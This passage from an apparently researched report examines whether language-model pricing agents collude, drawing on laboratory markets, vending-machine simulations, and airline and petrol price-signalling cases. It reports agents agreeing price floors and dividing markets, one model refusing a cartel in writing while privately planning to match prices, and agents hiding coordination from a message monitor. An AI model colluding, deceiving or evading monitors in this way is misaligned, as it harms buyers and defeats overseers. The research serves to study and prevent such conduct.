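| Language model and a Q-learner that is still learning | $1.58 | 8% | never |
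| Larger and smaller model (32 and 14 billion parameters) | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% | never |

The markup halved when one seller was less patient than the other. According to the threshold formula, it should have disappeared, because the impatient seller's discount factor was 0. But in a typical run, the patient seller stayed at about $1.65 and the impatient one charged $1.60. When a rival charges $1.65, the most profitable price for a single round is about $1.55, so the impatient seller was mostly responding sensibly to its rival's high price.

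The wording of an instruction about patience also matters. When Fish and colleagues told both sellers that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, prices hardly moved, and the models' notes mentioned price wars more often than before. A general remark about the future evidently affects prices much less than an instruction to ignore it.

The result on unequal data is the most relevant to protocols. When one seller couldn't see its rival's past prices, it settled on a price and held it, and the other undercut it slightly. A listing that both sellers can read would remove this inequality and might raise the markup in this market from 7% back to 22%. Keppo and colleagues didn't test the case where neither seller can see the other's past prices, which would be the natural comparison with a market that has no common listing.

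They conclude that pairing a language model with a Q-learner "disrupts coordination entirely". That is true of stability, since prices kept fluctuating. But when the Q-learner kept learning, the lowest price available to buyers in the final round was still 8% above the competitive level on average, slightly more than in the market with unequal data, where prices settled.

Model size made almost no difference to the price. When the two models differed in size, the larger one set the price early and the smaller one gradually followed, but the price took more than twice as long to settle as it did with two equal models.

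Keppo and colleagues measure the markups for three, four and five sellers against $1.47, which is the competitive price for two. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, and the same demand formula puts it at about $1.37 for three, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. This raises the markups to about 46%, 23% and 15%. Three sellers did better than the reported 36% suggests, because they reached $2.00, the price that maximises their joint profit in this market. Five sellers never settled on a price, but their prices were still noticeably above the competitive level.

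Keppo and colleagues also reran four of the combinations with GPT-5-mini, five times each. The combinations ranked in much the same order, with markups of 57% for two patient sellers, 42% with unequal data and 36% with unequal patience. Two impatient sellers priced 29% below the competitive level, close to cost. Two patient sellers charged $2.31, well above the price that would have earned them the most. The model seems to have taken its instructions to extremes in both directions, which is hard to reconcile with it working out the best strategy.

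### Four companies' models in one market

Lee's October 2026 experiment comes closest to a market with agents from many vendors. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds in Calvano's market, where the competitive price with four sellers is $1.33 and the joint-maximum price is $2.05. The sellers ran the cheapest models from four companies, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee tested markets with four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, and one copy of each model, and ran every combination 20 times.

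| Market | Average share of collusive gain | Average price | Runs that settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | $2.29 | 19 |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | $1.91 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | $1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | $2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | $2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | $1.82 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | $1.56 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | $2.06 | 1 |
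| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | $1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | $1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | $1.41 | 5 |

Sellers can capture a low share of the collusive gain even when prices are high. In most of the all-GPT runs, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that buyers left and profits collapsed. Buyers paid more in the all-GPT market than in any other, but a regulator who looked only at the sellers' profits would have thought they were competing.

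Gemini kept prices higher, mainly because it started higher. Gemini sellers opened at $3.00 and Claude sellers at $2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly levelled off, so markets that started higher tended to stay higher. DeepSeek sellers did far better in markets with Gemini than among themselves. Claude opened lower and followed its rivals down, and markets that combined it with DeepSeek or GPT ended up less collusive than the average of the two corresponding single-model markets. GPT never stopped adjusting its prices, and two GPT sellers were enough to keep most markets from settling.

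The price leader did not earn the most. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged $1.85 and DeepSeek $1.79, and the 6-cent difference shifted about a quarter of the possible collusive gain from Gemini to DeepSeek. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee writes that the same order appeared in the market with one of each, but the reported figures put Claude slightly ahead of DeepSeek there. Economists have long known this pattern from industries where followers price just below a leader and take its customers. An investigator who looks for the firm that raised the price will therefore find one that gained relatively little.

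These results renew doubt about whether such agents are really colluding. After the first 30 rounds, a Gemini seller that had just been undercut lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller 18%. A seller that dropped to $1.50 while the other three held $2.05 would raise its profit per round from 0.20 to 0.34. The high prices lasted because the models seldom tried such a cut, and there was little sign that punishment deterred them. In four of the all-Gemini runs, the sellers stayed at their opening price of $3.00, earned less than half the competitive profit, and described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

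Whether a threat or inertia keeps prices high makes little difference to buyers, but it strongly affects how long the high prices would last. A rival with a better program could undercut models like these and keep most of the gain.

Lee's ranking of the models shouldn't carry much weight. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning behaved quite differently from GPT-5.2 in Fish's experiment, so knowing which company made a model predicts little about how it will behave. The effects of mixing particular models are also uncertain. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only the drop in the market with one of each model remained statistically significant, and on only one of Lee's two main tests. The result for Gemini with GPT changed direction between the two days Lee collected the data.

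### Dividing products between sellers

Agents may also divide a market without communicating. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, gave two sellers two products to make. One seller could make product A for $40 and product B for $50, and the other had the opposite costs. Each round the sellers chose quantities, and each product's price was 100 − Q/2, where Q is its total quantity. The sellers didn't know the game would last 50 rounds. The researchers tried six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and both sellers in each game ran the same model.

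If the sellers compete in both products, each makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for $63.33, and each seller earns about $1,444 a round. If each makes only its lower-cost product, it sells 60 units at $70 and earns $1,800. A seller that then sold 20 units in the other's market would gain an extra $200 for one round. By the threshold formula, a discount factor of about 0.36 is enough to deter this, so dividing this market is easier than holding the price at $6 in the paper market.

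In the run that Lin and colleagues show in detail, two GPT-4.1 sellers divided the products completely. Buyers' total gain from trade fell to about 73% of its competitive level. In another run, the sellers did the same with costs of $49 and $50, where specialising saves very little. One GPT-4.1 seller wrote in its notes that it could monopolise a product at $70, the price calculated above, and that it should watch for retaliation in the other product.

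Nobody told the models to divide the market, but the instructions weren't entirely neutral, because they said that producing very little of a product, "or even none", might be justified if it raised profits, especially when costs were high. The sellers' costs also made it obvious who should take which product. Three shops dividing a hundred schools among themselves would find this harder, and a channel for sharing information about customers could help them more. Lin and colleagues say that sellers never returned to a product they had given up, although one Claude seller considered doing so in its notes.

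In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Half of the pairs combined models from different companies. Without measures against collusion, 71% of the 90 runs ended in strong or severe market division, and 50% in severe division. The researchers grade each run by how much more the sellers specialise, and how much more concentrated each product's market is, than under competition. Lee reports that pairs from different companies did about as badly as pairs of the same model. Market division therefore doesn't seem to require that the sellers use the same model.

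### One model behind many sellers

If Finch, Heron and Wren each ask the same language model what to charge for a printer, the model may work like the shared pricing component in design D, although no vendor meant to sell one. Going by Lee's opening prices, two shops that both used Claude would have started at the same price, $2.50, with no protocol between them and no history to learn from.

Sellers may also come to share instructions. Fish and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT Store, where users publish ready-made versions of ChatGPT, already offered several for pricing in early 2024, so competing sellers could end up using identical wording. More speculatively, they mention that if a company trained its model on sellers' queries, information could pass between sellers through the model. They ruled this out in their own experiment by keeping their queries out of training, but left the wider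 question open.

A common starting price isn't collusion, however, and the evidence that sharing a model raises prices is weak. Lee's markets with more than one model averaged 0.31 of the collusive gain and those with a single model averaged 0.40, a difference that could easily be chance. This comparison may understate the effect of sharing, because in most of the mixed markets each model still ran two of the four sellers. Only one market had four different models, and it averaged 0.02. But that market included GPT, which unsettled nearly every market it was in. The three markets that paired GPT with another model averaged about 0.07, so the lack of sharing may explain very little of the low average.

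In Lee's study, all the sellers had the same information and could not communicate, yet changing only the models moved the average share of the collusive gain from −0.15 to 0.92. In Keppo's experiment, hiding one seller's prices from the other cut the markup from 22% to 7% with DeepSeek, and from 57% to 42% with GPT-5-mini. The choice of model can therefore matter at least as much as price visibility, which is the main thing a listing changes.

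None of these experiments varied both the model and the protocol, so they can't show which would matter more in a real market. But they do give a reason not to assume that a protocol's listings are the cause if prices rise after many sellers join it, because the sellers may have adopted the same two or three models at about the same time.

### Evidence from German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory predates language-model agents. *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. According to Lee's summary, in places with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had. This suggests that the software softened competition between the two, because a lone adopter's margin should also have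 risen if the software had only helped each station track demand or costs.

The study can't show how the software raised prices. The researchers had no list of stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in pricing behaviour. They also couldn't tell whether two neighbouring stations had bought from the same vendor. The programs may have learned to avoid price wars, as Calvano's did, or both stations may have used the same vendor's pricing rule. Faster reactions alone could also have raised prices. Lee's review cites Brown and MacKay's finding that prices can rise for all sellers when only some of them adopt faster pricing technology.

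Petrol is also unusually well suited to tacit collusion. It is nearly identical everywhere, and a station has few rivals, which can't move away. An online shop may compete with hundreds of sellers, and its customers' agents can compare them all in seconds. More importantly, the petrol software was built to set prices, while a language model has tendencies from its general training, such as opening at $3.00, that studies of petrol stations could not reveal.

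Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have adopted generative-AI pricing tools. They also cite research showing that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, though better pricing could explain this even if competition did not weaken. Keppo and colleagues say they used laboratory markets because language-model pricing was too recent to have produced much public data. A study like the German one would need to record which model each seller used, as well as when the seller started using it.

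## What changes when the agents share a message channel?

AI sellers that can write to each other often propose a common price within a few rounds, even when nobody has told them to collude. How much more buyers pay as a result is less clear. Some agents break the agreement at once, and some buyers refuse the higher price. Several studies report what the agents wrote but include few or no prices.

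### A private channel and a public board

The experiment closest to the question is a pricing game in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Over repeated rounds, three to eight agents sold goods and competed by setting prices (a Bertrand game). All paid the same wholesale price, and each had the goal of maximising its own profit.

In the textbook version of this game, the goods are identical and every customer buys from the cheapest seller. Suppose the wholesale price is 10 and everyone charges 14. A seller that charges 13.99 takes the whole market, its rivals respond in kind, and the price falls to 10. The threshold formula shows how hard it is to stay at 14. If the whole market yields a profit of Π and there are n sellers, each earns Π/n while they cooperate, a cheat earns almost Π for one round, and nobody earns anything once the price war starts. The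 sellers can therefore hold the price if

δ ≥ (Π − Π/n)/(Π − 0) = 1 − 1/n,

which is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. Larger groups need more patience.

When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors. In round 1, one agent wrote that they all paid a wholesale price of 10 and that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". It also offered to "coordinate who covers which niches", so it was inviting the others both to fix prices and to divide the market. Each agent already knew its own wholesale price, but from this message the others could see that a rival paid the same and wanted to cooperate. The agents colluded explicitly, though whether that binds the firms that own them is a separate legal question.

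Anthropic then removed all the direct channels, but the agents could still read a public listings board, and they used it to match each other's prices to the penny. The board is a small version of design B, the listing that rivals can read. If the matched prices were high, a protocol that blocked messages between sellers but left their catalogues open would leave much of the problem in place.

However, sellers can match prices at any level. Under full competition in the textbook game, they would all charge 10, so their prices would also match to the penny. Anthropic describes the result as collusion but gives no prices or profits for either version of the game. It also doesn't say how many times it ran the game or whether eight agents colluded as readily as three.

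The agents may also have chosen the same price because they were so alike. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents built on the same model gave a branch of their code the same name. Anthropic says that agents in real use presumably "won't all be Claudes", which suggests that the ones in its experiments were. Running the pricing game without a channel or a board would have helped separate the board's effect from the effect of the agents' similarity, but Anthropic doesn't report doing so.

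A message channel doesn't always help agents cooperate. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. The agents could communicate, but they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

### When buyers can refuse

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) ran the same market with and without a message channel and reported the prices. In a double auction, sellers state the price they want (an ask) and buyers state the price they will pay (a bid). Five sellers and five buyers, all running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round. The auction matched the highest bids with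 the lowest asks and set the price halfway between them, so a bid of $94 and an ask of $92 led to a sale at $93. The researchers started the two sides far apart, with asks between $95 and $100 and bids between $80 and $85.

In ten sessions, each seller could send one message per round to all the others, who read it in the next round. In another ten, sellers couldn't send messages. The instructions didn't suggest any use for the channel, though the researchers expected capable models to treat its existence as a hint.

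When the sellers could exchange messages, their average ask stayed above $90, the midpoint between cost and value, and their asks moved closer together over time. Without messages, they stopped asking for more than $90 after the first ten rounds. Agrawal and colleagues note that, in an earlier experiment, Wu and colleagues also found higher prices when sellers could talk.

The five sellers with the channel nevertheless earned less. Together they made $451 on average over 30 rounds, against $613 for the sellers without it. They seem to have earned less because they sold much less. Their average sale was at $90.52, a margin of $10.52 a lot, which implies about 43 sales out of a possible 150. The other group sold at $87.71 on average, which implies about 79. By the same rough arithmetic, the buyers' total gain fell from about $980 to about $410. The channel therefore hurt buyers mainly by reducing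 the number of sales, and a regulator who looked only at the prices of completed sales would miss this.

The difference in sellers' profit could be due to chance, because the 95% interval for the group without messages runs from $385 to $919. The sellers with messages were also turning more of their high asks into profit by the end, so they might have earned more than the sellers without them in a longer market.

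The $90 that Agrawal and colleagues treat as the competitive price is a weak benchmark. With five sellers and five buyers who each trade one lot, any price between $80 and $100 matches supply to demand, so an ask of $95 could be hard bargaining by a single seller. Comparing the two sets of sessions is more informative, since only the channel changed.

The sellers without messages could see every rival's current ask and all the asks from the previous five rounds, much as a listing would let them, and their prices still fell. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's result unless its agents were matching each other at low prices or the markets differed in some important way. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and a newer model might use the same information more effectively. The buyers in the auction could also hold out for a better price, which shoppers facing a posted price usually can't do.

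In separate sessions with the channel on, Agrawal and colleagues compared sellers running GPT-4.1, sellers running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a mixed group of three GPT sellers and two Claude sellers. The average sale price was $91.44 for the GPT sellers, $88.63 for the Claude sellers and $89.37 for the mixed group. Claude sellers were more willing to lower their asks to get a sale, and in the mixed group the asks settled just below $90. The mixed group earned the most, $638, but the intervals overlap too much to conclude that it did better. A shared channel evidently doesn't guarantee that models from two companies will keep their asks high.

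Instructions from the seller's own side had a larger effect. When the researchers added a message from a chief executive who threatened to decommission any agent that failed to keep up its margins, the average sale price rose to $96.26. In other sessions, a second model read the sellers' messages, and the researchers warned the sellers in their instructions that they could lose their licences for colluding. If the second model gave a message its highest score for collusion, all the sellers had to keep their messages to five characters from then on. The average price in these sessions was $86.24, slightly lower than with no channel. But with both the threat and the monitoring, it was $96.16, so monitoring made almost no difference to sellers under pressure to earn more.

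The five-character limit is the closest any of these experiments came to changing the message format. Its effect can't be separated from the warning's, because the sellers faced both. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate within the limit, and agents in general may be able to hide coordination in harmless-looking messages.

### Taking turns

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* reports on a similar auction with 13 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Three sellers and three buyers submitted sealed offers over eight rounds, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint of its bid and ask. Any agent could privately message any other, whether buyer or seller. The instructions told the agents to maximise their total profit and didn't mention coordination. They also said a separate system handled risk checks, which may have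 made the agents less cautious.

OpenAI's o3 model read the records and scored the illegality of each agent's conduct out of 10. It gave a score of 7 or more in 75% of games for Grok 4, 71% for DeepSeek R1, 51% for o3 itself, 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 36% for Claude Opus 4 and 23% for GPT-4o. The lowest share was 19%, for Grok 3.

Some sellers went beyond a common price and took turns making the sale. In one game, a GPT-4o seller proposed that it ask 70 while another seller asked 71, so that it would get the sale, and that they swap roles in the next round. Each seller gives up half the sales but makes the rest at a high price. This divides the market over time instead of by customer. The sellers don't need to pay each other, but they have to agree on who goes first, which is much easier with a channel. A Grok 4 seller proposed a similar rotation and told another seller to sit out when a sale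 would be unprofitable.

Models from different companies appear to have joined the same schemes. One game with a rotation is listed under both Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both models proposed exact asks for the three sellers in ordinary English. Agents that can all read and write English can understand each other's messages without a protocol, though they still need one to deliver them.

The percentages are a poor measure of how often sellers formed cartels, because o3 also gave high scores to deals between a seller and a buyer. In one game, where agents couldn't write to others on their own side of the market, a Claude Opus 4 seller agreed to ask 40 while a buyer bid 64, so that they would trade at 52. They repeated this for several rounds, and o3 scored it 9. Such a deal may take business from other sellers by getting around the auction, but in most ordinary sales a buyer and a seller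 also agree on a price. The main results include such deals too. Agents on a shopping protocol would constantly exchange offers with buyers, so a monitor that scored messages as o3 did would raise many false alarms.

It is also unclear whether prices rose. One Claude Sonnet 4 seller wrote that the group had pushed the price from 66 to 83, but there are no average prices to compare games with and without the channel. There is also no count of the games behind each percentage.

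### Competing vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a longer and messier simulation called Vending-Bench Arena. Several models each manage a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. They buy stock from suppliers, set prices and can email each other. Andon Labs' newest results, in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), come from four games among the three models in the title. None of them colluded. Claude Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. Its predecessor, Opus 5, had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games.

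In one of those earlier games, from July 2026, a price agreement quickly failed, according to a TechCrunch report recounted by Reece (2026). Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and GPT-5.6 Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

The cut reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64. If the three machines had been sharing sales equally and all the customers had switched to it, its profit would have nearly tripled. Customers do seem to have switched, since Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, according to Syzov's *Claude Opus 5 became "ruthless" while running a vending machine* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the game. Opus 5 complained by email the next day and later matched the $2.14. GPT-5.6 Sol then asked the simulated management, which never intervened in anything, to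 penalise Opus 5 for breaking the agreement.

The channel gave the sellers a common price, but it also meant that the first seller to cheat knew exactly what price to undercut. At that point, the cheating had saved customers only one cent per purchase, since both machines were charging $2.14 instead of the cartel price of $2.15.

In an earlier Arena agreement, in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, but less than earlier models. Andon Labs' later *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed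 cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

These results show no steady trend, even among one company's models. Collusion may appear in one version, disappear in the next and return in the one after that. Four games are too few to show that Opus 5.5 never colludes, and it faced different rivals than Opus 5 did. But if two versions of a model can differ this much when both can email their rivals, evidence about a channel's effect will go out of date whenever companies release new models.

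A written refusal to collude may also be weak evidence that an agent will compete. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes a case in which Fable 5 turned down a cartel invitation in writing, saying that it "can't and won't" agree to fix prices, while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. An investigator would have needed the model's private reasoning or its later prices to find that plan.

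### The results side by side

| Experiment | What sellers could exchange | Sellers | Models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with channel | Private messages | 3–8 | Apparently all Claude | Explicit price floors by round 3 |
| Anthropic, without channel | Prices on a public board | 3–8 | Apparently all Claude | Prices matched to the penny, level not reported |
| Agrawal and colleagues, with channel | Messages to all sellers, visible asks | 5 | GPT-4.1 | Asks above $90, average sale at $90.52 |
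| Agrawal and colleagues, without channel | Visible asks | 5 | GPT-4.1 | Asks not above $90 after round 10, average sale at $87.71 |
| Agrawal and colleagues, mixed sellers | Messages to all sellers, visible asks | 5 | GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Asks just below $90, average sale at $89.37 |
| *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* | Private messages to sellers and buyers | 3 | 13 models, apparently mixed in some games | 19–75% of games scored 7 or more for illegality |
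| Vending-Bench Arena, July 2026 (Reece) | Email | 3 | Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Floor of $2.15 agreed, then undercut by a cent |
| Vending-Bench Arena, September 2026 (Andon Labs) | Email | 3 | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | No collusion in four games |

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments varied the protocol. The researchers switched a channel on or off, or shortened the messages, but no one compared free text with structured messages, or a market that runs on A2A or UCP with one that doesn't. The protocol could matter a great deal, because a UCP checkout has no obvious place to propose a price floor, while an A2A message can contain any text.

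To measure a protocol's effect, researchers would have to keep the models, costs, demand and instructions the same and change only what the sellers can exchange. Five versions of the market would cover most of the question:

| Version | What a seller can learn or send |
|---|---|
| 1. No contact | Its own sales and profits only |
| 2. Ordinary web | Rivals' prices from differently built web pages, and email |
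| 3. Structured listing | Rivals' prices and stock in a common format, with no messages |
| 4. Listing with notices | The same, plus short public notices in the seller's own words |
| 5. Listing with private messages | The same as version 3, plus free text sent directly to rivals over A2A |

Comparing versions 1 and 3 would show how a listing affects prices when sellers otherwise know nothing about their rivals. Adding notices or private messages to the listing would show how much free text matters. The ordinary web is the fairest baseline for a real shop, because sellers can already copy each other's web prices and send email. If prices are no higher in version 5 than in version 2, the protocol has added little to what sellers could do without it.

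Researchers would need to record the number of sales as well as the prices, since Agrawal and colleagues' buyers lost most from sales that didn't happen. They should also force one seller to cut its price for a round, as Calvano and colleagues did with their Q-learners, to see whether the others retaliate or just happen to charge the same. They would also need to repeat all five versions with several mixtures of models, or the result might apply only to near-identical agents.

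This would take more runs than most of these studies used. The average sale price in Agrawal and colleagues' auction differed by $2.81 between sessions with and without messages, but with ten sessions of each, even a gap that large could be chance. Judging by the spread of their results, researchers would need about 23 sessions of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, and about 90 to detect one half as large. Short pricing games are the realistic way to run that many sessions. Simulating one year of a single agent running a vending machine costs Andon Labs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, and a market needs several sellers.

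## Have shared price-messaging systems weakened competition before?

Sellers have exchanged prices through shared systems for decades, and prices have sometimes risen and sometimes fallen as a result. The US government alleged that large airlines fixed fares in the late 1980s through footnotes in the database that distributed their prices. Concrete prices in Denmark rose after the authorities published what each producer charged, but fuel prices in Germany fell after petrol stations had to report theirs. In Melbourne, petrol margins rose after a competition case ended one chain's access to its rivals' prices.

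### How airlines bargained in footnotes

The Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP) collected fares from nearly every US airline and sent them to the other airlines and to the computer reservation systems that travel agents used. In December 1992 the government sued ATP and eight airlines that owned it: Alaska, American, Continental, Delta, Northwest, TWA, United and USAir. All of them settled without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing. What follows is therefore the government's account, taken from the Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company* (1994), which explains the settlement and the reasons for it.

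An airline's entry for a fare contained the amount, a code for the type of ticket, the permitted routes, and rules such as advance purchase. The airline could also attach up to two footnotes, each with a short code such as "A" or "32". Many footnotes held dates, such as a *first ticket date*, when the fare was supposed to go on sale, or a *last ticket date*, when it was supposed to end. The airlines didn't have to keep to these dates and often changed them.

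Suppose an airline wants to raise a $200 fare to $220 on a group of routes. It files the $220 fare with a first ticket date two weeks away and puts the same footnote code on every fare in the group. Customers keep paying $200. A rival can agree by filing the same fare for the same routes and date, or make a counteroffer by changing the amount, date or set of routes. If some airlines hold out, the others postpone the date and keep negotiating. Once all the significant airlines have filed the same increase for the same day, their fares go up together. A Continental employee said new fares could be "delayed again and again until we have the full cooperation" of the other carriers.

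In the paper market, Heron lost a quarter of its weekly profit while it waited for Finch to follow a price increase. A first ticket date avoids that loss because nobody can buy at the proposed price until then. The footnote codes also let an airline accept higher fares at a rival's main airport in return for higher fares at its own. The department considered such trades important because there were thousands of routes, and airlines often wanted different prices on the same route.

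### An exchange between American and Delta

The airlines used last ticket dates to negotiate the end of discounts. The department reconstructs one such exchange from April 1989:

| Step | What the airline did | How the department interprets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | American offers a discount on a few Dallas–Chicago flights a day | An ordinary discount |
| 2 | Delta offers the discount on all its Dallas–Chicago flights, because demand is low | Ordinary competition |
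| 3 | American matches Delta on all its own flights, with a last ticket date a few days away | American doesn't want the wide discount to continue |
| 4 | American also files the discount for two flights only, with a first ticket date in the future | This is the limit American wants |
| 5 | American files the same fares, footnote code and last ticket date between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's main airports | American will withdraw these fares if Delta limits its Chicago discount |
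| 6 | Delta withdraws the wide discount and files one for two flights | Delta accepts |
| 7 | American withdraws the Dallas–Atlanta fares before their last ticket date | American keeps its side of the deal |

At the time, a Delta employee called the Atlanta fares "obvious retaliation". American also withdrew those fares early, which suggests that it had meant the last ticket date for Delta, not for customers. Many travellers ended up paying up to $138 more for a round trip between Dallas and Chicago.

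Without the matching codes, Delta might have taken the Atlanta fares for an attempt to win its customers and replied with more cuts.

### What the government alleged and what it restricted

The department alleged that the airlines reached more than fifty agreements in this way between April 1988 and at least May 1990, affecting hundreds of routes. In a declaration the department filed in court, an economist examined 29 of the 400 routes affected by one of these agreements and concluded that customers on those 29 routes had overpaid by at least $11 million.

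The department also objected to the system itself, alleging that the airlines had agreed to run ATP in a way that made coordination unnecessarily easy, even when they stopped short of fixing a fare. This allegation is the closest to a dispute over protocol design, because it concerns which fields a shared system should have. The department found that the ticket dates were wrong 54% of the time, and travel agents' screens didn't show the footnote codes at all. Both facts weaken the defence that the dates warned customers about price changes.

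The 1994 decree, which was to last ten years, restricted particular fields and practices:

| Field or practice | How airlines used it, or might have | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| First ticket dates | To propose increases before anyone could buy | Banned |
| Last ticket dates | To propose ending discounts | Allowed mainly for sales advertised to the public, or to match another airline's offer |
| Footnote codes | To link fares on different routes | No empty footnotes, and no two codes for identical footnotes |
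| Tags that group fares for processing | To replace the footnote codes | Hidden from other airlines |
| Fare codes | To send messages, for example by including a rival's initials | Only the fare class and the conditions of sale or travel |
| Fares that no sensible customer would buy | To propose an increase while a cheaper, identical fare stayed on sale | Banned if meant solely to communicate plans |
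| Timing of updates | To negotiate over fares that the public couldn't yet buy | No updates to airlines before the reservation systems get them, or more often than at least one of those systems updates |

The decree left airlines free to watch each other's current fares and respond to them. The department accepted that some coordination was inevitable in an industry where many routes have few airlines. It was trying to stop airlines from negotiating at no cost.

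Miller (2010), in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, compared parts of the industry that the case was more likely to affect with parts it was less likely to affect. Prices fell in response to the investigation, which supports the view that the messages had kept fares up. The drop doesn't show that restricting the fields worked, because an airline under investigation has other reasons to avoid raising fares.

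### Petrol chains that bargained with live prices

Sellers can also negotiate using only their current prices if they can see each other's changes quickly enough. Australia's largest petrol chains could do this through a data company called Informed Sources. They sent it the price at each of their stations every 15 or 30 minutes, and in return they saw all the other subscribers' prices. Drivers could not see this live data.

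In August 2014 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Informed Sources, BP, Caltex, Coles Express, Woolworths and 7-Eleven. It alleged that a chain could propose a price increase through the service and watch how its rivals responded. If they didn't follow, the chain could quickly withdraw the increase and might punish them.

Petrol prices in Australia's big cities move in cycles. They jump sharply over a few days, then fall for weeks as stations undercut each other. The chains all gain from a jump, but the one that goes first loses customers until the rest follow. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Informed Sources and the Role of Platforms for Facilitating Anticompetitive Communication*, show how live data can solve this problem. The detailed Melbourne data from the case are confidential, so they use prices from Sydney, where the same five chains dominated.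 The state government had started a public service there, FuelCheck, that published live prices. This is how one jump began in April 2017:

| Time | Price changes, in cents a litre |
|---|---|
| 4 April, 10–11 am | Woolworths raises three stations to 137.9 |
| 4 April, 2 pm | Caltex raises one station to 137.9 |
| 5 April, 1 pm | Caltex raises one station to 133.9 for three hours |
| 6 April, 11 am | BP raises one station to 137.9 |
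| 6 April, noon | BP raises 16 more stations to 137.9 and one to 139.9 |
| 6 April, 1 pm | Woolworths raises seven stations to 139.9 |
| 6 April, 2 pm | Caltex raises eight stations to 139.9 |

Hundreds of stations then raised their prices to 139.9. Byrne and colleagues call the brief early increases "flares". Five of the six stations that sent flares before the jump were in remote suburbs, where a high price for a few hours loses few sales. Without live data, rivals might not have noticed those prices in time, which would have made the flares useless.

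The claim that these were messages is an inference from the pattern of prices, though it's hard to think of another reason to raise the price at one remote station to exactly the level a rival had just tried. Three of the four researchers had worked for the ACCC on the case, and the fourth had worked for 7-Eleven.

Public access to the price data evidently didn't stop the chains from signalling in Sydney. Drivers use the data to find a cheap station nearby, and few would notice or care that a distant station had raised its price for an afternoon.

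Over time, chains in Melbourne used the private service to settle on a new pricing pattern, according to a talk by Byrne reported in UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*. Coles and BP led the increases and let smaller chains, particularly Woolworths, wait a few hours before following. The delay compensated the chains that waited, because they picked up customers in the meantime. When Woolworths pushed for longer delays, the leaders retaliated, in one case by pricing below wholesale cost for four weeks. There were 18 months of chaos, and the chains took about five years to reach a stable arrangement.

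Petrol margins in Melbourne were about 30% higher at the end of the 2007–2013 period than at the start, though that comparison can't separate the effect of the service from other changes in the market. The chains seem to have coordinated price increases without speaking to each other, whereas Australian petrol cartels in the 1990s needed 40 to 45 phone calls to coordinate one increase. People set the prices in Melbourne, and it took them five years to coordinate. Pricing agents that can test a signal every few minutes might need much less time.

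### What happened when one chain lost the data

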